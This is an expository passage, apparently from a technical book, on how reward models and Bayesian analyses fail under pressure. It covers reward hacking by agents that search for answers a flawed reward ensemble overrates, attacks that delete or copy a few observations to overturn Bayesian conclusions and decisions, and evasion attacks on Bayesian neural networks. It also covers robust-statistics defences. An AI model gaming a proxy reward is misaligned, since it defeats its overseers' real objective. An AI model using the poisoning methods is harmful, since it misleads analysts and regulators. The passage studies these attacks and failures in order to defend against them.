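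Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, separate the error in an ensemble's average from the disagreement among its members. If each of J reward models has an error variance of σ², and any two errors have correlation ρ, the average of their scores has an error variance of

σ² (1/J + ρ(J − 1)/J)

For a correlation of 0.5, an ensemble of any size is worth less than two independent models. Suppose that true quality and the errors follow bell curves with variance 1, and a search picks the highest-scoring of 10,000 answers:

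| Reward models | Error variance of the average | Score of the chosen answer | Its true quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 5.4 | 2.7 |
| 5, correlation 0.5 | 0.6 | 4.9 | 3.0 |
| Unlimited number, correlation 0.5 | 0.5 | 4.7 | 3.1 |
| 5, independent errors | 0.2 | 4.2 | 3.5 |

The first few correlated models help, but adding more barely improves the result. Disagreement between the models also doesn't reveal the part of the error they share. If five models all overrate an answer by 2, they agree as closely as if they had all scored it correctly.

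Afrin and Shihab prove that no analysis of the scores alone can separate the reward models' shared errors from the answers' true quality. If any pattern of shared errors were instead part of the true quality, every reward model's scores would stay the same. Telling the two apart requires comparing the scores with an outside measure of quality. A stronger reward model can serve as one, but noise in its judgments would look like an error shared by the whole ensemble. Afrin and Shihab therefore suggest using two outside measures with independent errors, such as a program that checks whether answers are correct and a separate judge.

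### High scores with little reported uncertainty

Reward models that agree on ordinary answers may all make the same mistake on answers far from their training data. Eisenstein and colleagues cite earlier findings that ensembles estimate uncertainty well for borderline cases but underestimate it for inputs unlike any in the data.

For example, suppose an answer's quality depends only on its length, rising by 1 for every hundred words up to 500 words, then falling by 1 for every further hundred. The training answers are all shorter than 300 words. A Bayesian reward model that assumes reward is proportional to length estimates that each hundred words adds 1, with a standard deviation of 0.1. For an answer of x hundred words, it predicts a reward of x with a standard deviation of 0.1x.

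The reported uncertainty grows with length, but so does the predicted reward. Subtracting two standard deviations leaves 0.8x, which still rises without limit. An ensemble of five has the same problem, because all five slopes are positive and even the lowest score rises with length. Subtracting λ times the variance does eventually stop the search. With λ at 1, the penalized reward is x − 0.01x², which peaks at 5,000 words. There the model predicts a reward of 50 with a standard deviation of 5, while the true quality is −40. A λ of 10 would stop the search at the ideal 500 words, but the training data provide no way to choose that value.

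The model violates realizability because a straight line can't represent the downturn. The same flaw makes its reported uncertainty too small, as it did for the agent that assigned no probability to the noisiest 1% of its options. A search for high scores will favour regions where this happens, because the penalty there is small compared with the error.

A better estimate of uncertainty can prevent this failure. Suppose the model allows for a change of trend beyond 300 words, which adds 0.5 to the standard deviation for every further hundred words. Subtracting two standard deviations now gives a score that peaks at 300 words, where the true quality is 3. The agent forgoes the additional 2 it could have gained at 500 words, but it avoids the collapse. The posterior mean alone would not have prevented the collapse, because the predicted reward still rises with length. An uncertainty penalty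 can therefore work when the model's uncertainty rises outside its data. This requires measuring distance from the data in the features that matter, because a model that reports high uncertainty about unusual lengths may still report low uncertainty about an unfamiliar use of lists.

Developers can also collect new human comparisons of the answers that the search finds, which gives the reward model feedback from the true objective, as Bayesian optimization relies on. Gao and colleagues estimated the benefit from their reinforcement-learning curve. If developers split a total distance d into k equal stages and retrain the reward model before each one, the final gold score rises by b·d·log k. This estimate assumes that distances add up across stages and that a and b stay the same, and they left both assumptions for later experiments to check.

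## How few changed observations can move a posterior

The sender who showed eight heads out of twenty tosses hid more than half of his evidence, but an attacker may need to hide much less. Researchers have reversed the conclusions of Bayesian analyses by deleting or copying fewer than 1% of the observations, without inventing any data. The posterior can be narrow both before and after the change.

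### The influence of one observation

If observations are independent once the unknown quantity θ is fixed, their likelihoods multiply, so the logarithms add:

log posterior(θ) = log prior(θ) + Σ log p(x_i | θ) + constant

Deleting observation i removes one term from the sum, and copying it adds the term a second time. Both amount to changing a weight w_i on that term, which is 0 for a deleted observation, 1 for an untouched one and 2 for one that appears twice. Let h(θ) be whatever the analyst cares about, such as θ itself or the cost of a decision. Naveiro, Caballero and Maroñas (2026), in *Steering Bayesian Inference and Decisions through Data Poisoning*, build their attacks on a formula for how the posterior mean of h responds to a small change in the weight:

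∂E[h(θ)] / ∂w_i = Cov(h(θ), log p(x_i | θ))

The covariance is over the current posterior. An observation has a large influence if h is unusually high or low at the values of θ that make the observation likely.

Suppose an analyst has 100 measurements of θ, with noise that follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. If she starts from a flat prior and the measurements average 0.2, her posterior has a mean m of 0.2 and a standard deviation of 0.1, and the formula gives each measurement an influence of (x_i − m)/100. The highest of 100 such measurements would be about 2.7. Deleting it lowers the posterior mean by 0.025, but her 95% interval, which ran from just above zero to 0.40, now includes zero. If the measurements follow the bell curve closely, deleting the 11 highest makes the posterior mean negative. Deleting 11 at random would typically move the mean by about 0.03.

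An observation's influence in this model grows in proportion to its distance from the mean, so an attacker who could invent a single value could move the posterior anywhere. Statisticians measure this weakness by the breakdown point, and heavy-tailed likelihoods reduce the weakness. The attacker Naveiro and colleagues consider has less power because he can only delete or copy genuine observations.

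### Twenty soil samples and seven homes

One dataset contains 152 soil samples from the banks of the river Meuse. An imagined regulator models the zinc in each sample using the site's location, elevation, organic matter, distance from the river and frequency of flooding. With all the data, the model links frequent flooding to more zinc, with a coefficient of 0.42 and a 95% interval from 0.18 to 0.66. A developer who wants to build on flood-prone land would like this link to disappear. In one of the most effective runs, deleting 20 samples reduced the coefficient to 0.05, with an interval from −0.21 to 0.30.

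For comparison, Naveiro and colleagues ranked the samples by how strongly each one supported a flooding effect and deleted the top 20. This reduced the coefficient only to 0.27, and the interval stayed above zero. Only eight of these samples were among the 20 that the attack removed, so an analyst who double-checked only the samples most favourable to her conclusion would have missed the other 12.

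Their other real dataset contains radon measurements from 919 homes in Minnesota. A regulator must decide whether a new home in Lake County needs work to reduce its radon, at a cost of 2,000. Under her posterior, the expected health cost of doing nothing is about 2,188, so she orders the work. An attacker who wants to avoid the work may delete homes outside Lake County from the data. Deleting seven homes in five other counties lowered the expected health cost to about 1,976 and reversed her decision.

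The deletions affected Lake County through *partial pooling*, in which a model estimates each county partly from its own homes and partly from a pattern shared by all counties, here the relationship between radon and uranium in the soil. Suppose log radon has a variance of 0.5 among homes in the same county, and county averages have a variance of 0.05 around the shared pattern. For a county with ten homes, the model then weights the county's own average and the pattern equally. If deleting data from other counties lowers the pattern's prediction by 0.1, the county's estimate falls by 0.05, although its own data are unchanged.

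In the attack on Lake County, a lower estimate of the county's typical radon level accounted for about 173 of the fall in cost, and a lower estimate of how much homes vary accounted for a further 46. Variation matters because the model describes the logarithm of radon, while the health cost is proportional to radon itself, so a wider spread of logarithms raises the average cost. Partial pooling usually helps, because it gives sensible estimates for counties with few measurements, but it also lets data from other counties affect a county's estimate, so guarding that county's own data is not enough to protect decisions about it.

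These results show what an attacker could do if he knew the data, the prior, the likelihood and, in the radon case, the regulator's utility function. Naveiro and colleagues also chose Lake County because its margin was narrow. If the work had cost 1,500 instead of 2,000, the same seven deletions would not have changed the decision. Even at 2,000, the best attack they found with six deletions only made the two costs equal. The regulator, like the judge who convicts at a probability of one half, is most exposed when her estimate is close to the point where her decision changes.

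### The oblivious Bayesian

Carreau, Naveiro and Caballero (2025), in *Poisoning Bayesian Inference via Data Deletion and Replication*, call the victim of a data-poisoning attack an *oblivious* Bayesian because neither her prior nor her likelihood allows for an attacker. They used data from a trial in Mexico that randomly assigned 16,560 businesses to receive microcredit or not. The posterior mean of the effect on profit was −4.71, and the 95% interval just included zero, so a policymaker would have had little reason to expand the programme. After the attacker deleted or copied 20 observations, the mean rose to 6.28 and the interval ran from 0.02 to 12.43.

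An attack can also leave most of the analysis looking the same. In a model of Boston house prices, Carreau and colleagues altered about 7% of the 404 entries and reduced the coefficient for the number of rooms from 3.2 to 0.8, while the coefficient for a house's age hardly changed. Repeating the attack with a different prior altered similar entries, so an attacker may not need to know the victim's exact prior if there are enough data.

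An attacker can also change the reported uncertainty. In a simulated regression with 200 observations, Naveiro and colleagues changed up to half of the data, a deliberately large share. The posterior variance of one coefficient rose from 0.014 to more than 0.2, while the posterior mean stayed within about 0.15 of its original value. Someone who wanted to delay a decision could use such an attack to make the evidence look weaker than it was.

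A Bayesian who knows how the attacker selects observations can do much better. In the example with 100 measurements, an analyst who knows that someone has removed the 11 highest can multiply her likelihood by the probability that 11 more measurements all lie above the highest one left, which returns her estimate to about 0.2. But if she makes this correction when nobody has removed any measurements, her estimate rises to about 0.48. As with the survey of incomes, she may not be able to tell from the data alone which case she is in.

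### Are other estimates any safer?

Non-Bayesian estimates can be just as fragile. In *An Automatic Finite-Sample Robustness Metric*, Broderick, Giordano and Meager (2020) found one business in the Mexican trial whose removal changes the sign of the estimated effect on profit. In a study of Medicaid in Oregon, removing less than 1% of the data changed the sign of some estimated effects on health. In Bayesian analyses of seven microcredit trials, both a simple model and a more complex one were also sensitive to removing a small amount of data.

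Checking every possible deletion is impractical. A dataset of 400 observations has about a billion subsets of four, and rerunning the analysis without each one would take more than 33 years at one second per run. Broderick and colleagues approximate each observation's influence and add up the largest ones. They can then rerun the analysis without those observations. If the conclusion changes, it is fragile, but if it doesn't change, some other small set might still overturn it. *Could dropping a few cells change the takeaways from differential expression?* (2023), which applies the method to gene-expression data, notes that the approximation works best for small deletions.

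Broderick and colleagues trace the fragility to a weak signal relative to the noise. It can occur when the model is exactly right and the data contain no gross outliers, and collecting more data does not remove it. The average of measurements that follow a bell curve shows why:

| True average, in standard deviations of the noise | Posterior standard deviations from zero, with 10,000 measurements | With 1,000,000 measurements | Share of the highest measurements whose deletion brings the average to zero |
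|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 2 | 20 | 0.7% |
| 0.1 | 10 | 100 | 4.5% |
| 0.2 | 20 | 200 | 10% |
| 0.5 | 50 | 500 | 30% |

More measurements make the posterior narrower, but an attacker who can delete a fixed share of them moves the average by the same amount however many there are. With a million measurements, an analyst's posterior mean can therefore be twenty posterior standard deviations from zero, and an attacker can still overturn her conclusion by deleting fewer than one measurement in a hundred. Her posterior correctly describes the uncertainty from random sampling, but not the effect of deliberate deletion.

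Strong effects are much less sensitive to a few observations. Some of the results that Broderick and colleagues examined survived the removal of 5% or even 10% of the data. They do not recommend discarding the fragile results, but they would be more hesitant to apply them to a somewhat different population. A Bayesian is no worse off than other analysts, but with plentiful data and a weak prior she is not much better off either, because her posterior mean is close to the ordinary estimate.

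### Altering the input to a trained model

An attacker who can't access the training data may still be able to alter the cases a model makes predictions about. *Evasion Attacks Against Bayesian Predictive Models* (Arce, Naveiro and Ríos Insua, 2025) describes an attacker who changes the description of a new case, within a limit, while its true outcome stays the same. The attacker may want to shift a single prediction or reshape the whole predictive distribution, including its uncertainty.

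In one simulated example, the outcome is −x₀ + 2x₁ plus noise with a standard deviation of 1. A Bayesian regression learns this relation almost perfectly from 700 data points. Changing the inputs by a total distance of 0.5 in the most damaging direction still moves the prediction by about 1.1. For typical inputs, the model's reported standard deviation stays within 1% of its usual value. The prediction may be accurate for a case that really had the altered inputs, but the model's uncertainty about the outcome assumes that the inputs are genuine.

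Researchers have disagreed about whether *Bayesian neural networks* resist such attacks. These models average the predictions of many networks whose weights are drawn from a posterior. *Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks to Gradient-Based Attacks* (Carbone, Laurenti and colleagues, 2020) gave a theoretical reason to think they do. Many attacks on image classifiers work out which small change to the pixels would increase the error fastest. Real images occupy a thin surface in the space of all possible pixel values. With unlimited data, very large networks drawn from the posterior make the same predictions on that surface but may differ away from it. For every network whose error increases in one direction off the surface, there is an equally probable one whose error increases in the opposite direction. These slopes cancel, so the average gives the attack no direction that increases the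 error.

The theorem assumes unlimited data, the exact posterior, and a prior that carries almost no information. A zero slope at the original image also doesn't guarantee that the prediction stays correct some distance away. Carbone and colleagues expected considerable protection in practice, and their experiments on small images seemed to confirm it, as did those in a follow-up, *On the Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks to Adversarial Attacks* (2022).

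*Attacking Bayes* (Feng, Rudner and colleagues, 2024) reported errors in the code behind these experiments. Among other problems, numerical overflow had set many slopes to zero, so the attacks failed for a reason unrelated to the theorem. For handwritten digits under the stronger attack, the earlier papers had reported 97% accuracy with one way of computing the posterior and about 94% with another. After the errors were corrected, accuracy fell to 2% and 0.1%. *Attacking Bayes* did not dispute the theorem, which concerns a limit that real networks do not reach.

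In their own tests on digits, Feng and colleagues used Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, the most exact method available for computing the posterior. Their Bayesian network classified 99.3% of unaltered images correctly but only 0.6% of altered ones. An ordinary network with the same structure classified 1.1% of altered images correctly. Across datasets and methods, they found no significant difference between Bayesian and ordinary networks.

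An attack can change a Bayesian neural network's prediction and also lower its reported uncertainty, which makes the altered images harder to detect. Feng and colleagues mixed equal numbers of altered and unaltered digits, rejected the most uncertain first, and averaged the accuracy on the remaining images over all rejection rates. On this measure, a perfect detector of altered images would score about 87.5%, random rejection 50% and the worst possible detector 12.5%. Against such an attack, three approximate Bayesian methods scored between 18% and 27%, so they mostly rejected the unaltered images first. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo scored 60%, slightly better than chance, but only 41% on pictures of clothing.

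In another test, the networks were trained on pictures of digits and were supposed to reject pictures of clothing as unfamiliar. The attack altered only the clothing pictures, and it made the networks more certain about them than about the digits. A reward model that penalizes uncertain answers relies on the same kind of signal, although these experiments did not test reward models.

Bayesian models can resist altered inputs better if they are designed to account for the alterations. For linear regression, *Generalization Certificates for Adversarially Robust Bayesian Linear Regression* (2025) replaces the usual likelihood with one that accounts for possible alterations, and the resulting posterior was consistently more robust in its experiments. Other defences model the attacker explicitly, and *A unified Bayesian framework for adversarial robustness* (2025) tests some of them against attacks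 including the one Feng and colleagues designed to reduce uncertainty. Naveiro and colleagues note that such defences handle inputs altered at prediction time, and see extending them to deleted or copied training data as a next step.

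## Robust statistics and the limits of bounded contamination

An attacker who can invent observations, rather than only delete or copy them, can move an average as far as he likes with just one. *Robust statistics* studies estimates that withstand such changes as long as they affect a limited share of the data. Its guarantees hold whatever the attacker wants, so they don't require a model of him. But they apply to averages and similar summaries of many data points, while an agent that acts on its highest score relies on a single data point.

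### Contamination and breakdown

The field's founding paper is Huber's *Robust Estimation of a Location Parameter*, from 1964. According to Hampel (1992), in *Introduction to Huber (1964) Robust Estimation of a Location Parameter*, it contained the first comprehensive mathematical definitions of what it means for a statistical model to be approximately valid. Huber assumed that the data come from the mixture

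(1 − ε)P + εQ

where P is the distribution of interest, ε is the contamination fraction and Q can be any distribution at all. Diakonikolas and Kane (2019), in *Recent Advances in Algorithmic High-Dimensional Robust Statistics*, use a stronger version in which an adversary inspects the sample and replaces a fraction ε of it with whatever values he likes. He can therefore also choose which genuine observations to destroy.

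Lecture notes by Po-Ling Loh list two aims for a robust estimate: small departures from the model should change its performance only slightly, and larger ones should not be catastrophic. The *influence function* measures the first. It is the effect on an estimate T of a tiny amount of contamination at a point x, per unit of contamination:

IF(x) = limit, as ε → 0, of [T((1 − ε)P + εδ_x) − T(P)] / ε

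Here δ_x is the distribution that always produces x. For the mean, the influence is x minus the mean, which is unbounded. For the median of a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, it is 1.25 for every x above the centre and −1.25 for every x below it. The *breakdown point*, which measures the second aim, is the smallest fraction of contamination that can push an estimate arbitrarily far. This is one observation for the mean and half the data for the median.

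Suppose an instrument takes 100 readings of a quantity whose true value is 10, with normally distributed errors that have a standard deviation of 1. Someone then changes ten of the readings, picked at random, to 1000. This raises the mean to about 109 but the median only to about 10.14, because the median now falls between the 50th and 51st lowest of the 90 unchanged readings.

Moving the ten false readings further away would not shift the median any more. With plenty of normally distributed data, its largest possible error in Huber's model is Φ⁻¹(1/(2(1 − ε))) standard deviations, where Φ⁻¹ converts a share of the bell curve into a position on it. An adversary who replaces the lowest readings with high ones can do more damage:

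| Contamination fraction | Median's largest error in Huber's model | Largest error if the adversary picks which readings to replace |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.01 | 0.03 |
| 10% | 0.14 | 0.25 |
| 25% | 0.43 | 0.67 |
| 40% | 0.97 | 1.28 |

More data would not reduce these errors, and no other method can guarantee smaller ones in Huber's model. When ε is 10%, two bell curves whose centres are 0.28 apart overlap so much that suitable contamination can make their data indistinguishable. Any estimate will therefore be wrong by at least 0.14 for one of them. On clean data, however, the median's variance is 57% higher than the mean's. *Optimal Robust M-Estimates of Location* (Fraiman, Yohai and Zamar, 2001) derives estimates that make the best compromise between this variance and the worst-case error.

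The median offers less protection against deletion. In one set of 100 measurements with a mean of 0.2, an attacker could make the mean negative by deleting the 11 highest, but would have to delete about 16 to make the median negative.

### Outliers in many dimensions

Suppose each data point now has 10,000 coordinates, each following a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. Nearly every genuine point then lies about 100 from the centre, since distance grows with the square root of the number of coordinates. An adversary replaces a tenth of the points with points one standard deviation above the centre in every coordinate. These also lie 100 from the centre, so they would pass any check of a point's distance or of a single coordinate.

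The false points raise the mean by 0.1 in each coordinate and the median by 0.14. Over 10,000 coordinates, this puts the mean 10 away from the true centre and the coordinate-wise median 14 away, so the median is the worse estimate here. The median's error can grow in proportion to ε√d, where d is the number of coordinates. Diakonikolas and Kane note that the geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to the data, can fail just as badly. The Tukey median, which combines medians taken in every possible direction, does not have this problem, but computing it is NP-hard, so no fast method is likely to exist.

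Diakonikolas, Kane and their co-authors found a practical alternative by looking for false points that act together. Outliers scattered in random directions mostly cancel out. To shift the mean by δ in some direction, a fraction ε of the points must lie about δ/ε away in that direction on average, which adds roughly δ²/ε to the variance there. In the example, the variance along the outliers' common direction is about 900, compared with 1 for genuine data. The *filtering* method uses this:

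1. Find the direction in which the data vary most.
2. If the variance in that direction is close to what genuine data would show, return the mean of the remaining points.
3. Otherwise, remove points that are extreme in that direction, using a rule that removes more outliers than genuine points.
4. Repeat from the first step.

The method doesn't have to find every outlier, because those it misses can't move the mean far. For bell curves, its error is of order ε√log(1/ε), however many coordinates there are. It needs on the order of d/ε² data points, or about a million in this example. *Being Robust (in High Dimensions) Can Be Practical* (2017) reduced the data requirements of the earliest version and tested robust methods on recovering a map of Europe from noisy data.

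How well filtering works also depends on what the analyst can assume about the genuine data. If she knows only that their variance is bounded, the best possible error is of order √ε. With 1% contamination, that is about 0.1 instead of 0.02, ignoring constants. The error is larger because the genuine data may then include rare, extreme values that contribute substantially to the mean, and the adversary can remove or imitate them.

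### How a likelihood treats outliers

In the example with ten readings of 1000, a Bayesian with a normal likelihood, a known standard deviation of 1 and a flat prior gets a posterior with mean 109 and standard deviation 0.1. She is almost certain that the quantity is between 108.8 and 109.2, although no reading is near that range.

Her posterior peaks where the pulls of the readings balance. A reading's pull is the slope of its log likelihood as θ, the unknown quantity, changes. For a reading at distance r from θ, the pull is

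- r for a normal likelihood
- 5r/(4 + r²) for a Student-t likelihood with four degrees of freedom and a scale of 1

The Student-t curve has heavier tails than the normal curve, so it gives distant readings a higher probability. A reading's pull on the estimate peaks at 1.25, when the reading is 2 away from the estimate, and falls to 0.005 at a distance of 990. Another solution is to model outliers explicitly, for instance by assuming that each reading has a 10% chance of being an error that could fall anywhere between 0 and 2000. The model then classifies a reading of 1000 as an error and gives it virtually no weight.

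An adversary who knows the likelihood would use less extreme values. He would put his ten readings where together they shift the estimate most, at about 12.2 for the Student-t model and about 14 for the model with an outlier component.

| Estimate of the true value, 10 | Ten readings changed to 1000 | Ten readings changed to do the most damage |
|---|---|---|
| Mean, or posterior mean with a normal likelihood | 109 | No limit |
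| Median | 10.14 | 10.14 |
| Posterior mean with a Student-t likelihood | 10.00 | 10.18 |
| Posterior mean with an outlier component | 10.00 | 10.37 |

Both Bayesian repairs do better than the median when errors are crude, but worse when errors are well placed. The outlier component does worst because it models errors as spread over a wide range, so it classifies a reading of 14 as probably genuine.

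Even with a heavy-tailed likelihood, the posterior can also understate its error. With 10,000 readings, a tenth of them placed at 12.2, the Student-t posterior would still be centred near 10.18, but its standard deviation would be only 0.012, putting the true value about 15 posterior standard deviations away. A Bayesian who knew where the adversary puts false readings could correct for them, but Huber's model allows Q to be any distribution.

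### Coarsened and generalized posteriors

This overconfidence arises because the likelihood multiplies any small misfit by the number of observations. The agent that swung between two false hypotheses about a fair coin had the same problem. Ryan Giordano (2025), in *Bayesian plug–in estimators and model selection*, gives a version in which the hypotheses put the probability of heads at 0.45 and 0.55. After 10,000 tosses, the posterior odds will typically favour one of them by hundreds of millions to one, purely by chance. Giordano points out that without the multiplication, a Bayesian could not reliably identify the true model when it is only slightly better than its rival.

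Miller and Dunson (2015), in *Robust Bayesian inference via coarsening*, changed what the analyst conditions on. She supposes that some ideal data follow her model and that the observed data are a slightly corrupted version of them. Instead of conditioning on the ideal data being equal to the observed data, she conditions on their being within a distance R. Since she rarely knows R, she gives it an exponential prior with mean 1/α. If she measures distance by relative entropy (another name for the KL divergence), the result is approximately

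posterior ∝ prior × likelihood^ζ, with ζ = 1/(1 + n/α)

This *coarsened posterior* gives n observations the weight of only nζ, and nζ never exceeds α. In Giordano's example, an α of 100 would reduce the typical posterior for the favoured hypothesis after 10,000 tosses to about 55%.

Miller and Dunson illustrate the method with a test of whether a coin is fair. The alternative hypothesis is that the probability of heads could be anything from 0 to 1, with all values equally likely. The coin really is fair, but small errors in the experiment produce 51% heads. To tolerate shifts of about 0.02, they set α to 1/(2 × 0.02²) = 1,250. If exactly 51% of the recorded tosses are heads, the probability that the coin is fair is:

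| Tosses | Ordinary posterior | Coarsened posterior |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 95% | 94% |
| 10,000 | 92% | 96% |
| 50,000 | 0.8% | 96% |
| 100,000 | 0.00005% | 96% |

The coarsened posterior can still reject the hypothesis when the discrepancy is larger than the tolerance. With 56% heads in 100,000 tosses, it gives a fair coin a probability of only 0.4%. But it remains uncertain however much data arrives, even if none of it is corrupted.

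Raising a likelihood to a power does not remove outliers, though. In the example with ten readings of 1000, the coarsened posterior for a normal likelihood would still be centred on 109. With an α of 20, its standard deviation would only grow from 0.1 to 0.24. *Robustifying likelihoods by optimistically re-weighting data* (2023) therefore considers distances that guarantee robustness, such as *total variation*. This is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. Moving 10% of the data can change it by at most 0.1, no matter how far they move. The coarsened likelihood is hard to calculate with such distances, so the method approximates the best-fitting parameters by reweighting the observations. Li, Nguyen and Lai (2026), in *Robust Model Selection for Discovery of Latent Mechanistic Processes*, add that choosing α can require dozens of runs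 of a slow simulation. They also note that coarsening has no formal guarantee of picking the right model and failed to do so in some simple experiments.

Knoblauch, Jewson and Damoulas (2019), in *Generalized Variational Inference*, let the analyst replace the likelihood altogether. Their *generalized posterior* is the distribution q that minimizes

average over q of [Σ loss(θ, x_i)] + D(q ‖ prior)

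A companion paper, *Robust Deep Gaussian Processes* (2019), explains that the analyst chooses the loss, the divergence D and the set of distributions q may come from. Ordinary Bayesian updating is the special case in which the loss is minus the log likelihood, D is the KL divergence and q may be any distribution. A loss that levels off for distant observations limits their influence much as a Student-t likelihood does. But the analyst must also decide how heavily to weight the loss against the prior. Doubling the loss makes the posterior narrower without any new evidence, so its width no longer follows from her beliefs alone.

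### How much can a slightly different model change the answer?

Miller and Dunson's method protects a posterior from small changes in the data's distribution. *On the Brittleness of Bayesian Inference* (Owhadi, Scovel and Sullivan, 2013) examines small changes in the model instead. It proves that for most common models, if the data are precise enough, changing the model by an arbitrarily small amount in total variation can move the posterior estimate to either end of its possible range, regardless of the number of observations. The paper calls this sensitivity *brittleness*.

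Their example is estimating the mean of an unknown distribution over values between 0 and 1. The first model has one parameter θ, equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, and larger values of θ put more of the distribution near 1. After a single observation of 0.5, the estimate of the mean is 0.5. The second model is the same except that, for every θ below 0.999, it divides the probability density in a tiny window around 0.5 by a billion. The window is so narrow that the two models are almost identical in total variation. But an observation inside it is now strong evidence that θ is at least 0.999. The probability of that rises from 0.1% to about 99.9%, and the estimate of the mean moves close to 1. A similar change to the model could move the estimate close to 0.

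One objection is that nobody would choose this second model without having seen the data. Owhadi and colleagues reply that a standard sensitivity analysis always looks for the worst prior given the data. Another objection is that the second model makes the observation about a million times less probable than the first model did, so an analyst who considered both would quickly discard it. They reply that ruling out such models also limits learning. In another example, the estimate before any data can be at most 0.5. If every distribution in the model must give the data a probability within a factor α of some reference value, the highest possible estimate after seeing the data is 1/(1 + 1/α²). This limit is 0.5 when α is 1, but then every distribution gives the data the same probability and the analyst learns nothing. It rises to 0.8 when α is 2 and 0.99 when α is 10.

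In *On the Brittleness of Bayesian Inference*, Owhadi and Scovel (2015) acknowledge that posteriors are robust when the class of priors has finitely many dimensions. Brittleness appears when an analyst fixes only finitely many features of the prior and leaves infinitely many unspecified. In *Review (MR3407720) for Mathematical Reviews*, which covers a companion paper, Evans questions whether such large classes are relevant. If a class includes priors concentrated on the most extreme answers, the posterior range will be wide whatever the data. He adds that real measurements have finite precision and that statisticians can test whether a prior conflicts with the data.

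The result also depends on how one measures closeness. *On the Local Lipschitz Stability of Bayesian Inverse Problems* (2019) measures changes in the log likelihood and finds that small ones cause only proportionally small changes in the posterior. By this measure, the two models in the example are far apart, because the narrow window changes the log likelihood of the observation by about 20.7 for almost every θ. Even so, the posterior becomes more sensitive to such changes as it becomes more concentrated. Measuring closeness between posteriors can make conclusions look more robust than they are. *Some comments about James Watson's and Chris Holmes' "Approximate Models and Robust Decisions"* (2016) warns that when a posterior is very concentrated, all the distributions within a fixed KL divergence of it may give similar answers even if the model is badly wrong.

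Evans's objections make brittleness less worrying for everyday analyses, but an adversary may be able to exploit the kind of closeness that the theorems use. A 1% bound on the total variation distance between a model and the truth does not by itself limit the error of an ordinary posterior, although for normally distributed data it limits the median's error to about 0.03 standard deviations.

### A small share of bad scores

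The median has this guarantee because a small group of bad observations can't move it arbitrarily far. The maximum has a breakdown point of one observation, however large the sample, which is why a few very noisy options among 10,000 were enough to mislead an agent that picks the option with the highest score. Reducing the share of bad scores to one in a million doesn't help if the agent searches ten million options.

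Robust methods can still protect earlier steps, such as training a reward model. Filtering could limit the damage from a minority of falsified comparisons in the training data, because training combines information from all the comparisons. Filtering would not correct a reward model that overrates unusual answers, and best-of-n sampling would still select for those answers.

An agent could also collect several scores for each option and use their median. Suppose five judges rate a million options, and each judge wildly overrates a random 1% of them. An option's median is far too high only if at least three judges overrate it, which happens for about ten of the million options. A search for the highest median will find one of those ten. With 15 judges whose errors were independent, there would almost certainly be no such option. But if the judges share their errors, as the reward models in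 an ensemble often do, adding more of them helps much less. An adversary who can choose which scores to change needs to alter only three of the five million to make the agent choose his preferred option.

### When most of the data are bad

If more than half of the data may be false, even the median has no guarantee. An adversary who controls 80% of the observations can produce four false groups that look just like the genuine one, each centred on a different value. There is then no way to identify the real group from those observations alone.

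*Learning from Untrusted Data* (2016) shows that when most of the data is corrupted, an algorithm can still produce a short list of answers, at least one of which is close to the truth. This is called *list-decodable* estimation. *List-Decodable Robust Mean Estimation and Learning Mixtures of Spherical Gaussians* (2017) explains that if a fraction α of the data is genuine and has bounded variance, the algorithm gives on the order of 1/α candidates, one of which is within about 1/√α of the true mean. When only 1% of the data is genuine, there are roughly 100 candidates and the error is around ten standard deviations, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors.

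The analyst needs some trusted observations to choose from the list. A few may be enough, because they only have to distinguish between the candidates, but the chosen answer can be no more accurate than the best candidate. For bell curves, *High-Accuracy List-Decodable Mean Estimation* (2025) reports that all earlier efficient algorithms had errors of at least order √log(1/α), which also limited the accuracy of methods that used trusted data to choose. An agent whose proxy scores are mostly wrong would likewise need some reliable measurements of its true objective.

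## Bayesian mixtures against arbitrary sequences

A median resists false data only while they are a minority, and a list of candidate answers is useful only to someone with a few trusted observations. Bayesian updating has one guarantee that requires neither. A *mixture predictor* averages several forecasters, weighting each by its prior and past success. Its total loss stays close to the best forecaster's on every sequence of outcomes, even if an adversary picks each outcome after seeing the predictions. This is the strongest result in favour of Bayesian methods against an opponent, but it concerns one particular way of measuring loss.

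### Ten bits for a thousand forecasters

Suppose several forecasters each state a probability of rain every day. The mixture initially gives forecaster k a weight w_k, with the weights adding to 1, and predicts the weighted average of the forecasters' probabilities. After each day, it multiplies each forecaster's weight by the probability that forecaster gave to what happened, then rescales the weights so they again add to 1. This is Bayes' rule with the forecasters as hypotheses.

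The measure of error is log loss, the same penalty as in the Monty Hall game. It is measured in bits when the logarithms are to base 2. An outcome that was given a probability of 1/2 adds one bit to the loss, and an outcome that was given a probability of 1/1,024 adds ten.

Let P_k(x) be the product of the probabilities that forecaster k gave to the successive outcomes in a sequence x. The same product for the mixture, M(x), equals the weighted sum of the forecasters' products, so

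M(x) = Σ w_j P_j(x) ≥ w_k P_k(x)

−log M(x) ≤ −log P_k(x) + log(1/w_k)

The first line holds because the other terms in the sum can't be negative, and the second follows by taking logarithms. Neither requires any assumption about where x came from. With 1,024 equally weighted forecasters, the mixture's total loss is therefore at most ten bits more than the best forecaster's, however long the sequence. *Memory-Based Meta-Learning on Non-Stationary Distributions* (2023) gives the same derivation, and *Precise Regret Bounds for Log-loss via a Truncated Bayesian Algorithm* (2022) describes the result for equal weights as well known.

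The mixture's loss relative to forecaster k stops growing because of how the weights change. Each time the mixture loses one bit more than forecaster k, that forecaster's weight doubles. A weight that starts at 1/1,024 can double only ten times before it reaches 1, and at that point the mixture's predictions match that forecaster's.

The mixture's regret is its excess loss over the best forecaster. Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi (2001) explain in *Worst-Case Bounds for the Logarithmic Loss of Predictors* that this regret is closely related to the redundancy of a code for compressing data. A file compressed with the mixture's predictions would be about ten bits longer than one compressed with the best forecaster's.

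A poor prior does little harm here. If a forecaster starts with a weight of one in a million, the mixture's total log loss exceeds that forecaster's by at most 20 bits. In Demski's argument about uncertain objectives, by contrast, the true objective might need a weight above one half to have any influence. The two cases differ because every day's weather provides evidence about the forecasters, whereas an agent may never observe anything that favours one candidate objective over another.

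### Coins of unknown bias

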